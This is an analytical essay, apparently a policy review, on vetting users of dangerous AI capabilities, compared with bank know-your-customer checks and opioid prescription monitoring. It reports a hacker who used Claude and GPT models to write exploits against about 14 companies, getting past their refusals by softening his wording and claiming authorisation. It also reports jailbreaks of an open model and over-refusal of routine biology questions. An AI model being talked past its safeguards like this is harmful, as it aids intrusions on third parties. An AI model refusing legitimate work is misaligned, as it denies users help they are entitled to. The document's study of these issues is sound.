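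Carter and Butchello based their framework on six case studies, interviews with 15 people and a workshop, so it reflects informed judgement and does not measure whether vetting reduces misuse. Their interviewees also warned that small laboratories may lack the staff to check users year after year, and that common signs of legitimacy favour established institutions over new or poorly funded ones, particularly in the Global South. They added that some scientists may not want to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests will cost them funding.

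### Banks and laboratories as precedents

Banks' "know your customer" checks are a popular precedent for vetting AI users. US rules require a bank to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows each customer's true identity, and to check lists of known or suspected terrorists. Banks examine riskier customers more closely, and may check who ultimately owns a company, whether news reports link it to crime, and its past transactions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) draws on these checks and suggests that AI developers could ask for identity documents, search terrorist lists and news reports, and review an applicant's earlier queries.

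Banks also keep monitoring customers after they open an account. A sudden rise in activity or a change of ownership can prompt questions, and an AI company could look for the same signs. When US banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers split their money into smaller amounts, and legislators made the splitting itself a crime. A decomposition attack similarly splits a harmful task into requests that look harmless. Google DeepMind cites the banking rule in support of penalising attempts to evade monitoring.

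To check what customers intend to do, Google DeepMind suggests borrowing from research institutions, where scientists submit protocols for dual-use experiments before starting work. An AI customer could submit a statement of intended use, and the developer could check whether later queries match it. Like Wybitul, Google DeepMind considers requiring permission only when someone tries to use a dual-use capability, so that most customers would never need to ask.

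*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a proposal for how states should manage advanced AI, also recommends know-your-customer checks, but compares them to controls in biotechnology, where people must justify a request for hazardous materials and get authorisation. Providers would keep safeguards on for new anonymous accounts but could remove them for enterprise customers. They could also revoke access from anyone who tried to jailbreak the model, and that person would have to pass identity verification again to return.

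These precedents show that an industry can check its customers on a large scale, though they don't show whether bank checks prevent much money laundering.

### Four benefits that can come apart

Supporters of vetting tend to present its benefits together, but there are four distinct claims, and evidence against one may leave the others standing.

One way vetting can prevent misuse is by excluding attackers who can't produce the required evidence. How well this works depends on how hard the evidence is to fake or steal, and on whether attackers already have it. Requiring a biosafety certificate will stop an amateur but not a certified scientist with bad intentions.

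Vetting can deter people who could pass the checks but don't want their names tied to misuse. This works only if they believe that someone would notice the misuse and that punishment would follow. A criminal using a stolen identity, or living where the police will not act, has less to fear.

Vetting also gives investigators a record to work from. A verified name and a log of requests can help them find the culprit and prevent a second attack, even if the check failed to prevent the first. The record is less useful if colleagues share an account or the provider keeps no logs. Wybitul expects the $2 identity check to provide mainly this record and some deterrence, and relies on professional certificates for the riskiest subjects.

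Finally, vetting lets a company loosen safeguards for honest users. Wybitul argues that this can be a strict improvement if the company asks for verification only where it would otherwise refuse. A legitimate user can then accept the refusal, as before, or pass the check and get an answer.

This last benefit can remain even if determined attackers find another route. Suppose 10,000 security testers and 100 criminals want a public model to write an exploit, but it refuses everyone. The company then opens the capability to anyone who passes a check, and 9,000 testers and 5 criminals pass. The other 95 criminals use an open-weight model instead, but they would have done so anyway if the company had kept refusing everyone, so their attacks don't result from loosening the safeguards. The change allows 9,000 testers to do their work, at the risk of whatever extra damage the 5 criminals can do with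 the better model.

The 5 criminals gain little from passing the check if the open-weight model is nearly as good, but the testers gain less too. The worse that model is, the more both groups gain and the more the quality of the check matters. In biology, comparing the number of criminals and legitimate users isn't enough, because one missed misuser with a dangerous pathogen could outweigh the benefit to thousands of scientists. Wybitul's claim that safety need not suffer assumes that a provider can make verification strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries.

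The case for vetting also depends on what the company would do without it. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company's generally available models block most cyber work, so a security tester who passes the check gains access that the public does not have. If a company instead adds a check to a capability that anyone could use, honest users bear a new burden, as Wybitul acknowledges, and the company has to justify it by the attackers the check excludes, deters or helps investigators to catch.

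## The case against vetting, and what the dispute turns on

Critics of vetting argue that it may prevent little harm, because attackers whom an AI company turns away can use another model. They also object that vetting burdens honest users and gives the company the power to decide who gets the best tools. Most of these critics were writing about Mythos in mid-2026, when export controls and over-cautious classifiers were also causing problems. Some of their complaints are more about those problems than about vetting.

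### Attackers can use another model

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) makes the most direct argument that misuse will move elsewhere. It appeared on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, while Anthropic's Fable was still suspended. Uren first argues that open-weight models are now good enough that ordinary hacking no longer requires a frontier model. Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, came out in late January, about two months after Anthropic's Opus 4.5. An independent evaluation found it competitive with the leading closed models on structured security tasks, though worse at discovering and exploiting flaws.

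Uren then describes a hacker whose working files reached the security firm OALABS Research. He apparently lived in Addis Ababa, and he used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He was careless enough to edit his résumé on the server he used for the attacks. Many of his prompts were vague, but Claude filled the gaps by researching exposed services, writing exploit code and collecting data. He claimed to be running an authorised test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one policy violation and Claude flagged nine. Each time, he got through by softening the wording and repeating that he had permission.

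Like Wybitul, Uren argues that requests alone don't reveal a user's intent, but concludes that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". Uren says governments should instead strengthen the security of public and private systems to prepare for a world in which anyone can run a Mythos-level model on a desktop computer.

The Addis Ababa case supports vetting about as much as it undermines it. The hacker succeeded because nobody asked him to prove that he had permission, whereas applicants for Anthropic's Red Team Access now have to supply evidence of real testing work. Uren's conclusion therefore also depends on the claim that the hacker could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model he could run himself. Uren reports no test of this claim and concedes that open-weight models could not yet run a whole campaign unaided.

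The gap soon narrowed. In August the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that the model can build complete exploits on its own and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Even before that release, AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, had estimated the capability lag in cybersecurity at only four to seven months.

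Some blocked users may not need an open-weight model. Schneier pointed out in the spring, in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos and already available to the public, and that the company Aisle had reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. But OpenAI restricted the default GPT-5.5 too, so a rival closed model doesn't by itself let attackers get around vetting.

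Switching from closed models could even make attackers more dangerous. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers who used closed models had to keep setting up fake accounts and knew that the provider was logging their work. If anyone discovered them, the logs would expose their methods and targets. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, freed them from that risk. Saxe thinks an attacker could easily retrain it to accept any request and run it privately on eight high-end chips. Defenders, meanwhile, could not use Mythos, which runs on servers where Anthropic's staff watch for misuse around the clock.

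Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, proposes giving up selective access but keeping the monitoring. The strongest closed models would be widely available, and staff would detect abuse and respond quickly. Saxe expects defenders to gain more than attackers from a tool that both have, because defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their software before releasing it. This approach would preserve some deterrence and a record for investigators, but it would no longer exclude anyone in advance. It also depends on good monitoring, and ten flags in more than 1,000 sessions is discouraging. The hacker's willingness to use closed models so extensively also suggests that logging deters some attackers much less than Saxe supposes.

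### Honest users bear the cost

*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a test in which the biologists Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick put one question to Claude and four open-weight models. They asked how saponin, a soap-like plant compound, helps remove human DNA from a clinical sample so that a laboratory can study the microbes in it. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 answered, and Quick, an expert in the method, graded its report at 75%. The best reports from the open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro earned 85%, and DeepSeek's cost five cents.

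That was one question and one grader, but the problem is wider. In *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings*, Wintermute, Watson and colleagues (2026) found refusal rates of 7% to 74% on routine biology tasks, depending on the model and the software around it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, said it used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after safeguards on American models blocked its requests.

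Supporters can reply that vetting would solve the problem of these refusals, since a verified biologist should get an answer. But vetting can do this only if the check is open and reasonably quick. Anthropic had announced its first biology participants less than a month before Constantinides and Quick ran their comparison.

Others doubt that the restrictions were justified to begin with. In *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a guest essay Cremieux published in June, an anonymous biologist argues that all technology is dual-use, so anyone who wants to regulate a new technology strongly must show that its balance of benefit and harm is unusually bad. The biologist says Anthropic has not shown this, because it keeps the contents of its biosecurity tests private, so outsiders can't judge whether a high score means danger. BioMysteryBench, a biology test that Anthropic does share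 with applicants, did not inspire confidence, because one question asked which human organ a dataset came from when the genes were from a mouse.

Mistakes in one test don't prove that the private tests are faulty, but they are a good reason to let outside experts inspect them. The essay's appeal to history is weaker. The argument is that companies build products to satisfy customers, and such products have rarely been dangerous enough to need regulating in advance. A good record over many ordinary products gives little reassurance if the concern is a single engineered pandemic. The biologist also mentions India and Turkey, where controls on medicines are looser and misuse is supposedly not a major cause of death, but gives no figures.

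The essay also criticized Fable 5 for blocking questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. Anthropic addressed much of this in August by letting Fable handle more everyday requests, such as interpreting laboratory results.

The two objections partly conflict. If Constantinides and Quick can get a better answer elsewhere for five cents, Claude's refusal did them very little harm. Critics who believe attackers can easily switch models should expect many honest users to switch too. Refusals do the most harm to people who need a capability that only the closed models have, or whose employers won't allow the alternative. Saxe also sees a risk to everyone else: if Western companies turn to Chinese models, systems under Beijing's indirect control could run commands on their servers.

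### Who decides who gets access

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organisations privately lobbied Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview in the two months after it was announced. Security firms had competed on talent, data and infrastructure, and now they also needed an AI company's approval. A firm with Mythos might find flaws that its rivals couldn't. Selective access is also good business for the AI companies, which can sell their most powerful hacking tools while assuring the public that only defenders have them.

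Critics worry that a company will favour its own commercial interests. The Decoder reported that in June Anthropic quietly reduced Fable 5's performance for customers who were building their own AI software or hardware, while Anthropic was developing apps that competed with its largest customers. After complaints, it agreed to tell customers when they were getting a weaker model. In Fortune (2026), Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, called it appalling to lose access "in an under the table fashion". These limits weren't part of a vetting program, but they help explain why people don't want to depend on one company's discretion.

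Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues more broadly that restricted access leaves control of AI with a few firms, and that spending on keeping attackers out takes money away from making infrastructure more secure. The second point seems overstated for Project Glasswing, which restricted access in order to help infrastructure providers and software makers find their flaws. Z.ai also used the concentration argument when it launched GLM-5.3, saying that advanced defensive tools should reach open-source developers and small security teams, as Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. Z.ai has its own commercial interest, since it competes with the companies it was criticising.

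Handing the decision to governments would create other problems. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports that officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos during the export-control episode, and warns that governments could make such decisions in secret and with little public approval. Leicht, who writes about AI policy, suggests a further conflict of interest, because an intelligence agency that knows of unpatched flaws would like to learn which of them a new model can find, so that it can exploit them before anyone repairs them.

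Published criteria leave less room for favouritism, and both companies have moved towards publishing them since the spring. A right of appeal like the one gun buyers have would also help. Toh and Jain's proposal that regulators or independent institutes assign the access tiers would go further, but Leicht's concern would then apply to any regulator close to the intelligence services.

### Vetting to buy time

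Some people accept that open-weight models will catch up but think vetting is still worthwhile in the months before they do. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* takes roughly this view. It credits Project Glasswing with giving trusted defenders time to scan and patch their systems. But securing critical infrastructure may take years, while AI advances over months, so it expects well-resourced organisations to gain a temporary advantage.

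The time turned out to be short. On June 2, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards. Less than four months later, Fasano and colleagues wrote that such models "have now arrived".

It is less clear whether defenders made good use of those months. Anthropic acknowledged in June that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws had become the bottleneck. Even a published fix can help attackers. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could use repairs to the Firefox browser to build a working attack before users received the update. The paper recommends keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them faster. The head start is therefore most useful to organisations that can update their systems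 quickly, and much less useful to a small utility running old software.

Lambert has questioned whether the delay prevented much harm. In the autumn, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, Lambert saw little public evidence of change. Lambert wrote that if Mythos itself had leaked in April, there would have been more attacks but no sudden jump in risk, and the world would have been "more or less fine". After a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people called Black October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* but admitted being nervous about it.

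The fairly calm September is weak evidence about what an April leak would have done. Defenders had been using Mythos for months by the time attackers had GLM-5.3, and that head start may have kept September calm. The calm doesn't prove that the head start worked, though, since Lambert may be right that the danger was smaller than many people feared.

### A simple model of the disagreement

Much of the dispute comes down to five quantities. Call the vetting check a gate, and compare it with letting everyone use the capability:

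- H is the harm malicious users would do through the gated source if it had no gate.
- b is the share of that harm the gate blocks.
- s is the share of blocked users who switch to another source.
- r is the harm a switcher does there, relative to the harm they would have done through the gated source. If r is 0.6, they do 60% as much.
- F is the cost of false refusals, in the same units as H.

The net benefit of the gate is then:

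H × b × (1 − s × r) − F

The gate blocks H × b, but a fraction s × r of that harm comes back through the other source. Here are two cases with invented numbers, setting H at 100 and leaving out F:

| | Weaker substitute | More dangerous substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Harm the gate blocks (b = 0.8) | 80 | 80 |
| Share of blocked users who switch (s) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Relative harm of a switcher (r) | 0.6 | 2.5 |
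| Harm that switchers do elsewhere | 24 | 100 |
| Net effect on total harm | 56 less | 20 more |

In the first case the gate averts 56% of H, and it is worthwhile if false refusals do less harm than it averts. In the second it adds 20%, so it does harm even if it never turns away an honest user. These figures are illustrations, not estimates for AI or any other field.

The gate backfires when s × r is greater than 1. If half of blocked users switch, it backfires once r exceeds 2. A stricter gate doesn't change this threshold, because b only scales the result, but it does more damage if the substitute is dangerous enough to cross the threshold.

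Uren in effect argues that s and r are both close to 1, so the gate averts almost nothing and only the drawback F remains. Lambert thinks H is smaller than the warnings implied. The anonymous biologist considers H unproven and F large. People who want vetting in order to gain time believe that s × r is well below 1 now but will rise as open-weight models improve.

Saxe's warning about unmonitored attackers suggests an r above 1, but this may be less likely for hackers than for drug users. A patient may prefer prescription tablets to heroin and do themselves far more harm when they have to switch. A hacker usually wants to do damage, or at least to steal as much as possible. If an open-weight model let them do more damage or steal more, most would presumably choose it even if nobody blocked them from the closed one. The exceptions are attackers who hadn't realised how good the alternative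 was and those the closed provider would have caught. Saxe also expects attackers to avoid closed models anyway. If so, H is small, and the gate neither prevents nor causes much harm.

The formula compares a gate with open access. If a company instead uses vetting to loosen a refusal that had applied to everyone, the misusers it misses do extra harm equal to H × (1 − b) × (1 − s × r), assuming they would otherwise have switched at the same rate as everyone else. With the figures in the first column, the extra harm is 14% of H, which the company has to weigh against the value of the work that the program makes possible.

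### What the model leaves out

The formula leaves out deterrence, so it understates what vetting achieves unless b includes people who could pass the check but hold back because the company would know who they are.

This model also leaves out delay. It treats s and r as fixed, but both depend on what else is available that month. Suppose a gate averts 56% of the harm for five months and none after that, because an equally capable open-weight AI has appeared. The model does not count what defenders do in those five months. If they repair flaws that attackers would have used, H is permanently lower, even for attackers who never used the gated AI. If they do nothing, some attackers may carry out the same attacks five months later.

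Averages can also mislead, because attackers differ so much in skill. Suppose a gate blocks 100 people, including 10 experts who would have done 80% of the harm. All 10 experts switch to an equally good model, and the other 90 people give up. Since s is 0.1 and r is 1, the formula implies that the gate averts 90% of the blocked harm, but it averts only the 20% that those 90 people would have done.

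Finally, attackers can share access. If vetting turns away 80 of 100 equally dangerous attackers but one of the 20 who pass sells access to the 80, it has blocked almost nothing. Anthropic's user limits and its rules for testing firms address this kind of diversion, but no such rules apply to someone who runs an open-weight model. Saxe expects criminals to start selling access to open-weight models, much as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. A blocked attacker could then switch to one without buying expensive chips.

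## Whether prescription monitoring reduced risky prescribing

In the formula for a gate's net benefit, b is the share of harm that the check blocks in its own channel. Research on PDMPs gives some idea of how large b can be, because economists have compared prescribing between states that did and did not make doctors check the database. They mostly counted risky prescriptions, which are only a rough guide to harm. Overdose deaths also depend on what blocked patients did next, including whether they turned to heroin or fentanyl.

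### What the database can reveal

A PDMP is best at exposing doctor shopping, in which a patient gets prescriptions from several doctors who don't know about each other. Each prescription may look reasonable, but together they can add up to a dangerous dose or a supply to sell. Buchmueller and Carey studied patients on Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled Americans. Half of those who had ever had an opioid poisoning had at some point received opioids from five or more prescribers within six months, compared with 18% of the other patients.

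Many risky patients don't doctor-shop, though. A third of the patients who obtained more than seven months' supply of opioids in half a year had a single prescriber. And many people who misuse opioids are not patients. Meinhofer's *Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs* cites a 2013 survey in which 46% of people who had misused opioid painkillers got them free from a friend or relative who had a doctor's prescription. The database records those prescriptions under the friend's or relative's name.

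### Optional checks changed little

Between 2007 and 2013, seventeen states introduced a prescription drug monitoring program without requiring doctors to use it. Buchmueller and Carey found no sign that these programs reduced opioid misuse in Medicare. Most of their estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the share of patients using five or more pharmacies rose. Because a new database has few records, they also counted each program as starting six months later and got much the same result.

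The most likely explanation is that few doctors checked the databases. Two years after Rhode Island let prescribers search its database, officials estimated that prescribers searched it for only 10% of prescriptions. Doctors complained about paperwork, interference with their clinical work and prescription histories that were hard to interpret. Some states gave them legal immunity for not checking.

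Meinhofer tested this explanation by separating three dates for each program: when pharmacies began reporting, when doctors and pharmacists could search the records themselves, and when the law required them to search. The data were federal records of the controlled drugs that pharmacies, hospitals and practitioners bought from 2000 to 2013. Neither the start of reporting nor direct access had a significant effect. The requirement to search reduced opioid quantities by 9% and stimulant quantities by 11%. The fall in stimulants is useful evidence because growing caution about opioids alone would not explain it. But purchase totals can't show whether the drugs no longer bought would have gone to people who misuse them.

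### What mandates did in Medicare

Buchmueller and Carey used the insurance claims of a random 5% of patients with traditional Medicare and drug coverage, about 950,000 people in each half-year from 2007 to 2013. With individual claims from so many people, they could measure extreme patterns of use that disappear in a state average. They compared the change in the ten states that adopted must-access mandates with the change in all other states, whether or not those had a voluntary program.

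| Pattern in a half-year | Share of opioid users | Estimated effect of a mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Five or more prescribers | 2.3% | 8% fall |
| Five or more pharmacies | 0.6% | 16% fall |
| Four or more visits as a new patient | 1.3% | 14% fall |
| Overlapping prescriptions for the same drug | 9.2% | 6% fall |
| More than seven months' supply | 8.9% | 5% fall (weaker evidence) |
| Average daily dose equivalent to over 120 mg of morphine | 1.7% | None |
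| Opioid poisoning | 0.2% | No significant change |

Mandates modestly reduced doctor shopping. Of every 1,000 opioid users, about 23 had five or more prescribers, and a mandate reduced that number by about 2. If b were the share of such patients whom the check stops, it would be only 0.08.

Known doctor shoppers changed their behaviour more. Among roughly 42,000 patients who had already used five or more prescribers in six months, the share using five or more pharmacies fell by a quarter, and the share with four or more new-patient visits fell by 37%. Low-income disabled patients, who had the highest rates of apparent misuse, accounted for more than two-thirds of the overall effect on several measures.

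The averages also include some weak laws. The five states that required doctors to check even when they had no suspicions saw the largest falls in excessive quantities, although the differences between types of mandate weren't always statistically significant. Even the narrower mandates reduced doctor shopping. But Ukert and Polsky (2023) found that only the broadest mandates reduced opioid prescribing after an emergency visit among working-age people with private insurance.

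The mandates probably caused the changes in Medicare. Buchmueller and Carey found no similar effect on prescriptions for statins or antidepressants, and their results barely changed when they left out any one of the ten states. The pharmacy-shopping result is less certain, because there were signs that the decline began before the mandates took effect. Doctors may have started checking prescription records before they had to, or something else may have caused the decline.

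Buchmueller and Carey used the older version of difference-in-differences, which can give biased estimates when states adopt a policy at different times and its effect keeps growing. They saw no systematic growth in the effect during the first year and a half, which makes serious bias less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Some patients seem to have avoided the check. After a mandate, residents got more of their opioids from out-of-state prescribers (an increase of about a third of a standard deviation), though the evidence for this was weaker than for most of the other effects. Avilova (2018) suggests that crossing state lines may help explain why studies of PDMPs disagree. Researchers who count only prescriptions written inside the state will mistake some of this shift for a reduction in prescribing.

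### Separating mandates from pain-clinic laws

Several states tightened their rules on pain clinics at about the same time, partly to close "pill mills" that sold prescriptions to almost anyone. Dowell and colleagues (2016), in *Mandatory Provider Review and Pain Clinic Laws*, studied these rules together with required database checks, using national prescription data from 2006 to 2013. The combination reduced the amount of opioids prescribed by 8%. This is close to Meinhofer's 9% for required use, but the combined figure doesn't show how much the database checks contributed.

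The check seems to have mattered more in Kentucky. In July 2012 the state began requiring nearly all prescribers to consult its database before a first opioid prescription and at least every three months afterwards. *How Well Do Doctors Know Their Patients?* (Buchmueller, Carey and Meille, 2020) compared Kentucky with neighbouring Indiana, which had no such rule, using nearly every outpatient opioid prescription filled in both states, including those paid for in cash. Kentucky's law also regulated pain clinics, and 24 of them closed over the next three years. But prescribing in Kentucky fell by at least as much when pain specialists were excluded from the analysis. Most of the doctors who stopped prescribing opioids altogether had seldom prescribed them, unlike the heavy prescribers one would expect to find in a pill mill.

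Total opioid volume in Kentucky fell by about 10% relative to Indiana, mainly because doctors prescribed to fewer people. Buchmueller, Carey and Meille sorted patients into three groups. They defined shoppers as patients who used three or more prescribers or pharmacies in a quarter, a looser standard than the threshold of five they had used for Medicare.

| Type of patient | Fall in patients per prescriber |
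|---|---|
| Shoppers | 34% |
| Other patients with several prescriptions | 17% |
| Patients with a single prescription | 12% |

The 34% fall in Kentucky suggests a much larger b than the Medicare figure of 8%, although the two figures use different definitions of doctor shopping and Kentucky's mandate was unusually strict. The 34% figure also overstates how many shoppers lost their supply, because a patient refused by one doctor may still get prescriptions from two others.

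Doctors were more likely to stop prescribing to shoppers than to other patients, but most of the patients they dropped were not shoppers. The average Kentucky prescriber had about 44 opioid patients in a quarter before the mandate and lost about 8, of whom between 2 and 3 were shoppers. Patients crossing into Indiana don't explain these results, because the estimates hardly changed when the researchers excluded counties along the border.

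### Less favourable results

Not every study finds that mandates reduced prescribing. Medical Economics describes research in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* on patients with chronic pain not caused by cancer. In 13 states that passed laws restricting opioid prescribing, the changes in treatment attributable to the laws were small and not statistically significant. The laws studied included mandatory PDMP checks, dose limits and rules for pain clinics, according to Physician's Weekly. The researchers suggested that poor computer systems and exemptions for professional judgement might have weakened the laws.

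This result can be reconciled with the Medicare findings, because a mandate may hardly change the treatment of an ordinary chronic-pain patient who sees one doctor, yet still reduce the number of people who see five. The results also differ by type of risk. *The Effect of State Policies on Rates of High-Risk Prescribing* links mandatory PDMPs that share data, along with legal limits on duration, to a fall in the share of first opioid prescriptions lasting more than seven days, from 23.8% in 2007 to 14.9% in 2018. But PDMPs were not consistently linked to the much steeper fall in high-dose first prescriptions, which was associated with pain-clinic laws.

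In a 2025 literature summary quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Research on Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs (PDMPs)*, Joshi and colleagues still say mandates appear to be the most effective type of program for lowering prescribing, but they call the findings on overdoses inconsistent.

### Information or hassle?

A mandate can reduce prescribing in two ways. The patient's history may give the doctor a reason to refuse, or the doctor may decide that the prescription isn't worth the trouble of logging in. In *Hassle Costs versus Information*, Alpert, Dykstra and Jacobson (2022) estimated how much each contributed in Kentucky. They focused on emergency departments, where patients can't choose their doctor, and doctors have little time and rarely know the patient. Their data covered 16 million visits by privately insured adults under 65 from 2006 to 2016. They compared Kentucky only with the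 34 states that had no mandate during the study, to avoid comparing early adopters with late ones.

In their model, a doctor prescribes if the expected benefit to the patient, v, is at least as large as the burden of writing the prescription, c. The mandate raises this burden to c′ because the doctor now has to search the database. Patients whose v lies between c and c′ no longer get a prescription, whatever their history. The doctor does the search for the other patients and may lower v if it shows recent opioid use. For some of them, v then falls below c′, and they don't get a prescription either.

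If a patient has had no opioid prescription in the past six months, searching the monitoring database gives the doctor no new reason to refuse one. Any fall in prescribing to these patients should therefore come from the hassle of searching. For patients with recent prescriptions, both the hassle and the information found can reduce prescribing. Subtracting the first group's fall from the second's isolates the effect of the information, assuming that hassle deters doctors equally in both groups.

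| | No recent opioids | Recent opioids | All visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Kentucky visits | 62% | 38% | 100% |
| Fall in prescribing rate (percentage points) | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Part due to information | 0 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Part due to hassle | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The prescribing rate fell by 2.3 percentage points overall, or almost 9% of its earlier level. Information explains 1.9 points of the fall among patients with recent prescriptions. These patients made 38% of visits, so information explains about 0.7 points (0.38 × 1.9), or 31%, of the overall fall. Alpert and colleagues attribute the other 69% to hassle.

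The split is less certain than the two percentages make it look. A footnote in the paper gives about 50% for each cause, based on averaging information's share across types of diagnosis. But that average depends heavily on fractures and kidney stones, for which prescribing barely changed. Because the total fall in that group is close to zero, dividing by it makes information appear to explain twelve times the fall. Averaging the percentage points instead of the ratios brings information's share back to roughly 30%.

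A bigger problem is that "hassle" covers everything other than information about the patient. In a survey of Kentucky prescribers that Buchmueller, Carey and Meille cite, about three-quarters of respondents believed someone was monitoring them more closely after the mandate. Alpert and colleagues expect this had little effect, because the database had existed for years. If they are wrong, part of the 69% came from doctors' fear of scrutiny, which is closer to deterrence than fatigue.

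The total effect is uncertain too. Opioid prescribing in Kentucky was already falling faster than elsewhere, and allowing for that trend roughly halved the initial estimate of 5.2 points. Alpert and colleagues also tested the result by treating each of the 34 comparison states as if it had passed a mandate. Kentucky's fall stood out from the others in most versions of this test, but not in the strictest.

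### Fewer prescriptions, but not mainly fewer misusers

The information did help doctors find risky patients. Prescribing fell by about 20% for people who had used three or more prescribers or pharmacies in the previous six months, twice the fall for patients with recent opioid prescriptions in general. But if hassle explains most of the total reduction, a check can cut use substantially by making access tiresome, without identifying many misusers. A fall in use after a new check is therefore weak evidence about b.

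The hassle of checking the monitoring database deterred doctors mainly when the patient didn't clearly need opioids. Among patients with no recent opioids, prescribing fell by 4.5 percentage points for headaches, sprains and low back pain, which seldom call for opioids, but did not change for fractures and kidney stones. Alpert and colleagues conclude that hassle can improve treatment where careless prescribing is common. However, it filters patients by medical need rather than by how likely they are to misuse the tablets.

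Earlier prescription monitoring fits this account. Before electronic databases, some states made doctors fill in triplicate forms, with copies for the doctor, the pharmacy and the state. These paperwork-heavy programs greatly reduced opioid use. The first electronic databases collected records from pharmacies without adding work for doctors, and they had little effect on prescribing until mandates restored some of that work.

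In an emergency department, the hassle of prescription monitoring falls on the doctor, who gains little from the prescription and can weigh the patient's need against the trouble. With AI vetting, the applicant bears most of the hassle and decides whether access is worth the effort. A determined criminal may persist where a student or a busy security tester gives up, so the same amount of hassle could do less to exclude misusers than it does in prescribing.

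Making a check easier can also undo some of its effect. Alpert and colleagues estimate that removing the hassle entirely would raise opioid prescribing for conditions that seldom need opioids by at least 2.8 percentage points, or 7%. They weigh this increase against the time doctors would save, which is 13.5 hours a year for a family doctor by one estimate. They suggest states could streamline the search and add alerts about risky patients, so that the check relies more on information and less on inconvenience.

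## Whether blocked opioid users turned to heroin and fentanyl

Cutting prescriptions may not save lives if the people who lose their tablets switch to something more dangerous. Unlike pharmacy tablets, heroin from a dealer may vary in strength from week to week. Since about 2013 it has often contained fentanyl, a synthetic opioid about 50 times as strong as heroin. These dangers put r, the relative harm of a switcher in the formula for a gate's net benefit, well above 1. Prescription monitoring can still reduce deaths if s, the share of blocked users who switch, is small enough.

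### Heroin deaths after monitoring

The most alarming estimate comes from *Electronic prescription monitoring and the opioid epidemic* (KC, Kim and Liu, 2022), which used difference-in-differences to study states that began to require doctors to check the database. Prescriptions fell by 6.1% after a mandate, but heroin deaths rose by 50.1%, or 6.37 deaths per million people a year. Deaths from prescription opioids did not fall to offset this increase, according to Emory Business' *Mandated restrictions on opioid prescriptions have unintended and deadly consequences* (2024).

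Stronger mandates, such as those with legal enforcement or data sharing between states, reduced prescriptions but also increased heroin deaths, as we would expect if the mandates caused users to switch to heroin. But KC and colleagues found no statistically significant switching among states with less dependence on painkillers, less available heroin and better access to addiction treatment.

Balestra, Liebert and colleagues (2021) found a less extreme result in *Behavioral Responses to Supply-Side Drug Policy During the Opioid Epidemic*. They studied all electronic databases, with or without a mandate, that states introduced between 1993 and 2018. After a database came into use, deaths from common prescription opioids fell, but deaths from heroin and fully synthetic opioids such as fentanyl rose by about 14%, and total opioid deaths did not change. Hospital admissions for prescription-opioid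 poisoning also fell while those for heroin rose, and the total cost of treating opioid poisonings went up by 3%.

A 6% fall in prescriptions could plausibly raise heroin deaths by half, partly because heroin deaths started from a low level. KC and colleagues' figures imply about 13 per million people a year without a mandate. Another reason is that a small group of patients takes most of the opioids. In the private insurance records that Balestra and colleagues used, about 1% of members were long-term opioid users, and they consumed 85% of all opioids by strength. Most of the fall in prescribing came from these patients, who were also the most likely to be dependent.

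Two other papers also suggest that some users switched to illegal drugs. Balestra and colleagues report that Bokyung Kim (2021), in *Must-access prescription drug monitoring programs and the opioid overdose epidemic*, found that mandates increased heroin deaths. Mallatt (2018), in *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Prescriptions*, found that the databases reduced shipments of the painkiller oxycodone by 8%, mostly through a large drop in high-dose pills, and looked for substitution in rates of heroin-related crime. Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, cite Mallatt's paper as some evidence that people switched in response to monitoring.

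Crime is a less reliable sign of switching than deaths, because the number of recorded heroin offences also depends on how hard the police look for them. *Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs, Opioid Abuse, and Crime* found that the databases reduced overall crime by 5%. This is consistent with Mallatt, since heroin offences are a small part of all crime and could rise while the total falls.

### Results that point the other way

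Dowell and colleagues studied mandates together with pain-clinic laws and found that deaths from prescription opioids fell by 12%. They also estimated a fall in heroin deaths, but it was not statistically significant. Although this result doesn't show that the laws reduced heroin deaths, it also doesn't support the idea that patients switched to heroin in large numbers.

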